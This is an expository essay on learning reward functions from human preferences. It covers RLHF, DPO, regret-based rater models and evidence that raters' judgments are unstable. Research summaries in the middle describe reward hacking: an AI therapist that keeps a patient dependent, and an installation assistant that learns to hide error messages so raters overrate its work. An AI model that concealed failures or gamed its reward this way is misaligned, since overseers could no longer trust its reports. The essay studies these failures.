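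A small change to the prior fixes this example. If the assistant had given −3 a probability of 5% and split the rest equally between 1 and 2, it would stop locking the phone after being switched off twice. Another safeguard is to check whether any candidate explains the evidence. If the viewer switches the assistant off ten nights in a row, the probability of this is about two in a million even under its best candidate. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default when it sees a choice it had thought impossible, and a designer could extend the rule to very improbable choices.

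Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Broadening the prior makes this more likely, but it also makes worst-case planning more cautious, because each added reward function could make a harmless action look disastrous. A prior broad enough to cover the friend's midnight call might also include a viewer who would be furious if the assistant ever touched the phone.

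## What do comparisons between AI outputs measure?

Inverse reward design needs a designer who can write down at least a rough goal. Few people could do this for a good poem or a tactful reply, but most can read two poems and say which they prefer. Language model developers collect many of these judgments and fit a reward function to them.

### From comparisons to a trained system

A reinforcement learning system normally receives its reward from its environment. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced that reward with one based on the choices of human raters, who watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The raters didn't need to understand the algorithm.

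Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters see a prompt with two responses and choose one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score responses so that chosen ones tend to score higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

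To fit the reward model, the developer minimises

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the rater's choice. Suppose 75% of raters prefer response A to response B. If the reward model scores them equally, the average loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing. If it puts A ahead by 3, the loss rises to 0.80, because the model is confidently wrong about a quarter of the raters. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. So a 75% preference means a reward gap of about 1.1.

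Halpern and colleagues say that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. A 75% majority then counts as 100%, and the loss for that pair, considered alone, keeps falling no matter how far the chosen output's score rises above the other's.

In the last stage, the developer usually penalises the language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If π₀ is the model before this stage and π the model after it, training maximises

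E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A or B. With τ at 1, the trained model gives A three times as often as B, matching the raters. With τ at 0.1, it gives A about 59,000 times as often, so a moderate majority among raters can lead the model to give A almost every time.

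Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the rest into the loss gives

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−τ [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])).

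The loss function in direct preference optimization (DPO) contains only probabilities that the language model already produces, so the developer can train the model directly on the comparisons. DPO simplifies the computation but makes the same assumption about how raters choose as methods that train a separate reward model.

### Where developers still use human comparisons

Much language model training now relies on answers that software can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. As of 2026, Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Some preference data also needs no human rater. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or ask a model the same question with and without the instruction "respond in all lowercase"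 and mark the response that obeys as better.

The public doesn't know how much the leading models still depend on human comparisons. Lambert calls collecting this data the most opaque part of the process. A typical contract for several batches costs about $500,000, and contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Companies also pay for human comparisons to evaluate finished models. Arena, which runs a public site where people vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service.

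### A choice without consequences

A rater's choice between two AI outputs resembles revealed preference, but the rater doesn't have to live with the result. A shopper who picks the wrong bread has to eat it, and respondents in the *Exxon Valdez* survey had reason to think a yes could raise their taxes. Suppose the late-night viewer asks a chatbot for advice at eleven, and a rater compares "watch one more, you've earned it" with "go to bed". Whichever answer the rater picks, only the viewer risks being tired the next day because of the advice.

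The comparison isn't clearly a stated preference either, because raters may not be reporting what they want. They often work from detailed instructions, such as OpenAI's pages of guidance on ranking responses from an early model, InstructGPT, as helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater who follows such instructions closely applies the company's standard. Raters may also choose based on what they think the system should learn. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

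We could still treat the comparison as evidence about a reward function if we knew what the rater was comparing. A rater choosing between two poems may simply be judging how good each poem is. When the outputs are behaviour that unfolds over time, the rater could plausibly be judging at least two different things, which can lead to opposite preferences.

### Reward so far, or distance from the best course

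The usual assumption is that raters compare partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that they compare regret instead. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the return from behaving as well as possible from that point on. A segment in which every action is the best available has a regret of 0.

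Suppose a rater knows the viewer's rewards from earlier, 1 for an hour of videos and −2 for a tired morning, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The rater compares two clips that end at midnight, one in which the viewer watches videos and one in which the viewer goes to sleep. The partial returns are 1 and 0, so a rater who goes by partial return prefers the first clip 73% of the time. When the tired morning is included, the return is −0.8 for watching and 0 for sleeping, so the regrets are 0.8 and 0. A rater who goes by regret therefore prefers the second clip 69% of the time.

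Knox and colleagues give the example of a car heading at speed towards a brick wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its partial return is higher than that of a car that has just escaped a crash with only a scrape. Most people would surely say the second car was driven better. The two models also differ in how they account for luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but if it was a bad bet, it has positive regret under a version of the formula that averages over possible outcomes.

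To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared pairs of short drives. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a participant's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%.

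That is a modest advantage, and neither model predicted individual answers well. But this advantage probably understates the difference between the models, because the researchers chose some of the pairs to help the partial-return model learn. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons. With many comparisons, both models did well.

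A rater can judge regret only if they know roughly what the best course would have been. Knox and colleagues expect raters who lack expertise to be less likely to know this. For instance, a rater who underestimates how tiring late nights are may prefer the wrong clip.

### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if raters judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. The optimal advantage is the regret of each action with the sign reversed, so the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less than 0.

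If the scores are exact, this mistake does no harm in the original environment. A system that maximises the total score will take an action that scores 0 at every step, and those actions are also the best under the true reward. The scores are the true rewards after potential shaping, with V as the potential. In the viewer example, they are the altered rewards that made an assistant switch the screen off on a Friday. The raters' knowledge that late nights lead to tired mornings has become part of the reward, and it remains there even after late nights stop leading to tired mornings.

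Comparisons between segments of equal length show only differences in total score, so adding 0.1 to the score of every step would fit the raters' answers just as well. But a system that loses 0.05 a step by moving in a circle would then gain 0.05 a step, and could score higher by circling forever than by finishing the task. Subtracting 0.1 from every step can instead make the system end a task that it should continue.

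Knox and colleagues checked this on small simulated maps. In 75 of 1,080 runs, a system that treated the learned scores as rewards performed differently from one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. In 73 of those runs, the difference was in the direction they had predicted from whether circling increased the total score. Adding steps after the end of a task, which are worth 0, to the behaviour that raters compare helped by bringing the best scores closer to 0, but it didn't remove the bias.

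Chatbot developers have mostly avoided the problem, perhaps by accident. They usually train a model to maximise the score of its current reply, not the total score over the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply can affect everything that follows, but it makes sense if the score measures regret, because a rater who judges a reply as a step in the conversation has already taken those effects into account. The distinction would start to matter if developers trained chatbots to maximise the sum of these scores over many turns.

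### Means mistaken for ends

A more serious failure can occur when the learned reward applies to situations instead of actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. If she dislikes it, an assistant that assumes she likes it will cook more vegetables, when she would have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

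Suppose raters judge a segment of behavior by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The developer, however, fits a reward for each state on the partial-return assumption, which is that raters count only the rewards within the segment. If the raters compare single steps from the same starting point, the fitted reward of a state equals its value, up to a constant. A state that is useful only for reaching a goal then gets a high reward of its own.

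Marklund and colleagues show the danger with a three-state example. The system spends most of its time in a waiting state, worth 0. From there it can try to reach a stepping stone, for a reward of −1. From the stepping stone it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state, or it can stay where it is indefinitely.

Suppose the goal is worth 200 and the system has to wait 100 steps on average for each chance to reach the stepping stone. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 199, or about 1.95 a step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 10 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns 210, or about 2.06 a step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 10 a step. The system therefore stays there and never reaches the goal again, so its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible.

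In this three-state example, even a slight mixture of value into reward causes the failure if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the system can rarely revisit what people want and can easily repeat a step towards it. They point to a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success might keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming.

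This result is compatible with the more reassuring one about regret. On the stepping stone, the best action is to move on, so staying has positive regret and a negative score. A system rewarded with the exact advantage would have no reason to stay. The problem arises when the system is rewarded for being in a promising position, because it can get that reward again without making any progress.

### Training raters to fit the model

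Developers could change how raters answer instead of changing the model to fit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each drive, trained others to calculate one of these quantities, and reworded the question for a third group. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

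| Change | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return | Answers moved towards regret | Better learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No | Both |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect | Both |

Showing participants the quantity was only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training participants is more practical, but following the assumed model more closely didn't always lead to a better reward function. In the same game, participants trained to use partial return followed it more closely, yet their comparisons produced worse reward functions than those of untrained participants. The researchers' explanation is that partial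 returns can leave the reward ambiguous.

Training people to calculate regret didn't carry over to a new game, possibly because the training tired them. Untrained participants' preferences were also close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one reworded question significantly shifted preferences, but towards a different model from the one the researchers were aiming for. Most groups had nine or ten people, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

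Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people use their reward function to answer preference questions and aren't meant to change the function. This is plausible in the experiments, because the researchers had taught everyone what each outcome was worth in dollars. A participant who learned to calculate regret was applying the same dollar values in a different way.

A rater who judges advice to the late-night viewer has no set standard to consult for weighing tonight's fun against tomorrow's tiredness. The rater may choose the reply that recommends another video when asked which has the better immediate outcome, and the reply that recommends bed when asked which reflects better decision-making. If the rater already has a view of how much the fun and the tiredness matter, each question brings out part of that view, and a developer who knows which question the rater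 answered can use both answers. If the rater has no such view, the developer's choice of question in effect determines the answer.

One could test this by training two groups of raters to follow different models and fitting a reward function to each group's answers with the matching model. If training had changed only how people report their preferences, the two reward functions should recommend roughly the same behaviour, including in situations neither group had rated. If they recommended different behaviour, either the training had shaped the preferences or at least one model was still wrong. Agreement alone wouldn't prove that the raters' preferences were settled, since both groups might have picked up the same idea from their instructions.

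### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can report only on what they observe, and a chatbot may read web pages or run programs that never appear on their screens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters have to guess at the hidden part. It assumes that a rater estimates how good each piece of behaviour probably was, then chooses between them Boltzmann-rationally based on those estimates. Under this assumption, standard RLHF trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to raters.

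Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Leaving errors visible is then worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 3 − 3 = 0. But a hidden failure and no attempt both leave an empty log, so the rater can't tell them apart. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure values it at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, so the system learns to hide them. If the rater put the chance at 90%, hiding errors would appear to be worth only 0.3, less than the 0.5 for leaving them visible, and the system would do better to leave them visible.

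Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, because the system does better in training by making raters overestimate it more. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater assumes that silence means no attempt, the system learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the system gives up some real value so that raters underestimate it less. They proved that if each situation always produces the same observation, a system trained this way either behaves as well as possible or shows at least one of these two faults. DPO has the same weakness, since it relies on the same comparisons.

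A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for it. In four simulated tests where standard training failed, this correction led to the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. Sometimes the comparisons don't contain enough information. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the comparisons show only the average worth of the two cases. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors hidden can therefore fit every comparison. No real raters took part in these tests, and a developer would struggle to learn what each real rater believes about work they didn't see.

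### Raters who differ

Reward models usually pool the answers of many people, so a 75% preference for response A may mean that every rater leans towards it or that three quarters of raters always choose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest, its average value is 3.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because comparisons may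 show how many people prefer something but not how much they care. The fitted reward still ranks responses by their average value if the differences between raters act like the same random noise on every response. Under Borda count, raters can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to give each response a range of scores, which is wide where raters disagree. They tested this on data from some raters who judged helpfulness and others who judged harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 13% for a model that judged each response by the low end of its range.

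## Do raters have the preferences they report?

A rater who scores a chatbot's reply may have a firm view of it, a slight leaning or no view at all. The developer receives a number in every case and trains the reward model on it as evidence of what the rater prefers. Long before anyone trained AI systems on ratings, survey researchers and psychologists found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that how a question is asked can decide the answer.

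### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied a panel of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later surveys fit this explanation, since the distribution of answers changes a lot when people are free to say "I don't know".

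But unstable answers can still reflect real preferences, because answers can also vary when a question is vague or when people change their minds. The political scientist Zaller suggested that people have several considerations on a topic and answer from whichever comes to mind. Suppose the late-night viewer has three reasons for an early night and one against. If one comes to mind at random, the viewer will favour an early night 75% of the time, and each answer will rest on something they care about. Zaller later wrote that surveys can also miss opinions that people hold but can't put into words when prompted.

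### Preferences that change with the question

In *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between paired bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

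A 90% chance of $10 and a 15% chance of $60 are both worth $9 on average. Someone might, for example, choose the first bet but price it at $8 and the second at $12. If they stood by all three answers, a trader could sell them the second bet for $12, swap it for the first, which they prefer, and buy that back for $8, making $4 each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, so the prize has the most influence on the price, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

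AI developers collect both kinds of answer. A score for a single reply resembles a price, and a comparison of two replies resembles a choice. Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the scores as supplementary data. If raters reverse their preferences as the students did, a reward function fitted to the scores would rank some replies in the opposite order from one fitted to the comparisons.

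The wording of a question can also change the preferences people report. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When one programme would save 200 for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. A second group read that 400 would die for certain under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. To explain results like these, Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking in mind and construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient.

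Preference reversals have replicated well. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported them again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, and eye-tracking has since shown that people look more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when bidding. The disease problem also replicated in 2014 across 36 groups of participants, with an effect about half the original size. Some related findings have replicated less well. When economists repeated the kind of experiment in which social security numbers changed what people would pay, they found little or no effect for ordinary goods.

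### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining ratings without first checking whether the ratings express preferences. They also sort ratings into four kinds.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Typical sign | What to do with it |
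|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | Wild swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever seems relevant at the time | Different scores for the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
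| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Stable scores across time and wording | Train on it |

To tell non-attitudes, constructed preferences and careless rating apart, a developer can check when a rater's answers change. If they change when the developer shows the same item again later, that suggests a non-attitude. If they change when the developer rewords the item, that suggests a constructed preference, and if they change when the developer swaps the order of two responses, that suggests careless rating. The developer can also ask about several items that involve the same value and check whether the rater takes a coherent position. None of these tests detects a rater who consistently applies the wrong criterion. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test, and the developer will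 mistake a difference in interpretation for a difference in values.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They compared prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same rater's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was 54.9% in a much wider pool with the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the rest, the rater may have liked one reply better than the other.

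That left 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all the same. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

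They made these classifications by judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so every greeting or thank-you predictably counted as a non-attitude. More informatively, all 25 non-attitudes involved either small talk or factual questions. None involved matters of opinion, value-laden questions or requests for a piece of work, which are the cases that matter most for alignment. Because the researchers examined only repeats with inconsistent scores, the 44 cases don't show how often raters change their minds when they see the same reply twice.

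### The same request in other words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts, so we should expect less stable ratings than for a typical set of prompts.

No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. At first they counted any gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found 240 such cases out of 673 (35.7%). But they judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. Their detailed results imply that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as a consistent rater should.

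The other three pairs give a fairer test, because a researcher judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and a rater scored one version 100 and the other 0. However, only one researcher judged equivalence, and others could disagree. The first reactor prompt mentions rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximising power output, which might sound less sinister.

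Without identical repeats, it is also hard to say how much of the variation comes from the wording. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3 because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The same raters might have varied as much if they had seen identical wording twice.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

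Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of inconsistency here doesn't use repeats or rewordings. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of their scores drawn at random.

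A ratio near 1 means that the theme is a poor predictor of the rater's score. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

A high ratio could instead be a sign of careful judgment. The theme of child harm might include both a parent's question about online safety and a predator's request for help. A rater who scores both at 90 looks consistent, while one who scores the first at 10 and the second at 100 looks inconsistent, even if that rater would give exactly the same scores next week. People who condemn whole topics would then appear both stricter and more consistent, even if their preferences were no more stable than anyone else's.

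The appendix also supports a smaller figure than 18.6%. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure. Removing the inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 of these, or 11% of all prompts. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

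Developers couldn't easily screen for these raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people.

### Is a 75% tendency a preference?

Noisy-choice models allow for variation in people's answers. If a rater picks response A 75% of the time, we can say they weakly prefer A, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a modestly higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences. When someone's answers vary because they weigh different legitimate considerations at different times, the 75% is informative and training on it can be defensible. They object to extending this interpretation to non-attitudes, where the rater has nothing to weigh, and to answers that depend on the wording of a question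 or the order of the options.

Developers usually can't tell these apart, because each rater sees each pair of responses once. If 75% of answers favour A, every rater may lean towards A by three to one. Or half of them may always choose A while the other half toss a coin. Asking again helps. Someone who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If every rater has a p of 0.75, 62.5% of them will repeat their answer. In the mixed group, 75% will.

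A few recent studies have asked raters to repeat their judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called the reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, so people seem to have some idea of how firm their preferences are. Leaving ties aside, we would expect 68% agreement if raters picked their favourite 80% of the time, but also if 36% of the judgments were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses, and a single repeat can't distinguish the two.

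In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected more repeats. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and showed six of the dilemmas twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own most common answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from theirs about 34 to 38% of the time over six to ten showings, so most of these people clearly had some preference. They were less stable on dilemmas they found harder, and when they considered more of the patients' features. Those who took longer to answer were also slightly less stable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if carelessness were the main cause.

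Instability still makes people harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

When raters change their answers, the new answers are sometimes better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence at the start and end of a project. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44, and their agreement with each other was about 0.32. Experts were more consistent with themselves than non-experts were (0.51 against 0.39). But the study notes that perfect self-agreement would rule out having learned anything. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective a set of texts was, then scored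 them again. Their second scores agreed more closely with each other than with the scores each had given first, as if both had come to understand the task in the same way. A developer who excluded them for inconsistency would also discard these better second scores.

### Errors that averaging removes, and errors it doesn't

How much all this matters depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose each rater's score is off by a shared amount b plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average over n raters is

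b² + σ²/n.

If σ is 30 points, random error typically puts the average off by about 13 points with five raters and 3 points with 100. If b is 15 points, the average stays about 15 points off however many raters take part.

Two of the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms illustrate this distinction. On the software pair, individual ratings differed widely between the two versions, but the averages were only 1.1 points apart. On the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the wording caused that 14.9-point gap, adding more raters wouldn't close it. A developer could reduce the problem by writing each request in several ways and averaging the ratings across versions.

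Comparisons behave much the same way, except that random answers also weaken the result. Suppose 60% of raters have a view and choose the shorter of two replies 90% of the time, while the other 40% choose at random. The shorter reply then wins 74% of comparisons, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but it still ranks first. Now suppose the raters with a view choose the shorter reply only 60% of the time, while those without one choose the longer reply 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. The longer reply wins 56% of comparisons, so the reward model learns the opposite of what most raters with a view preferred.

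Some measurements are reassuring. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), replies appeared in random order and people chose the second almost exactly half the time, so order had no overall effect on them. It did affect the study's AI judges, one of which chose the second reply more than 60% of the time. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, with hidden repeats. They kept their label in 61 and 67 of 80 cases. One switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like random error. The other's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between two batches labelled on different days, and more labels from the same day wouldn't have removed that shift.

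A richer model of noise might absorb all of this, with separate terms for each rater's reliability, each item and the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that the four kinds of rating need different treatment, and that placing them all on one scale of noisiness hides the difference between an answer with no information about values and one that is informative only for a particular wording. This seems right as a warning about what the terms mean, but it isn't an objection to the models. A model with a term for wording can represent the reactor pair, but it needs data in which wording varies and raters see some items twice, and most preference datasets have neither.

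Collecting repeat ratings need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the rest. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 70% could easily score 60% or 80%.

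*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes tying raters' pay to how often they agree with their own earlier answers. In its analysis, self-agreement is often a better measure of a rater's quality than agreement with an expert, especially when the two replies are close. But paying for consistency gives raters a reason to be consistent even when they have no preference, and the easiest way is to follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply.

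## Do people's words or their choices tell a machine more?

A developer who has both a person's words and a record of their choices must decide how far to trust each. Economists compared the two long before AI assistants existed. In a typical experiment, some people say how much they would pay for something, and others can buy it with real money. The people who don't have to pay usually name a higher figure than the others are willing to pay, and economists call this gap hypothetical bias.

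*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. The typical gap is smaller, because a few studies with very large gaps raise the average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found that the stated value was 2.6 times the real payment on average, but the median ratio was only 1.35 and the highest was 25. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons.

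Survey designers can shrink the gap by warning respondents that people tend to overstate, persuading them that the survey may affect what happens, or asking how sure they are and discounting the unsure answers. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the average ratio was 1.42 with such corrections and 2.52 without. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and found that all three methods help. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) reports that asking about certainty can overcorrect.

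There is less agreement about which kind of question works best. Penn and Hu's 2018 review found less bias in choice experiments, where people pick between described options. But according to the Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt analysed 47 papers and found that indirect methods overestimate what people will pay by 10 percentage points more than asking them directly does. Findings on selling prices also conflict. The goose hunters of 1979 overstated theirs, but Penn and Hu's *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) found little or no bias in most studies of such prices, and none in its own experiment with jars of honey.

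Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate larger amounts by a larger factor. Their simplest model predicts a payment of $3.89 when the stated value is $7.18, and $10.24 when it is $26.55. If the factor were constant, an assistant could ignore the bias, because stated values would still be in the right proportions. Since the factor grows, the bias can change which option looks better. Suppose an assistant can get someone either three things they say they value at $7.18 each or one they say they value at $26.55. The single item is better by stated value, at $26.55 against $21.54, but the three items are better by what the person would probably pay, at $11.67 against $10.24.

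### Thirteen lotteries and a paragraph of instructions

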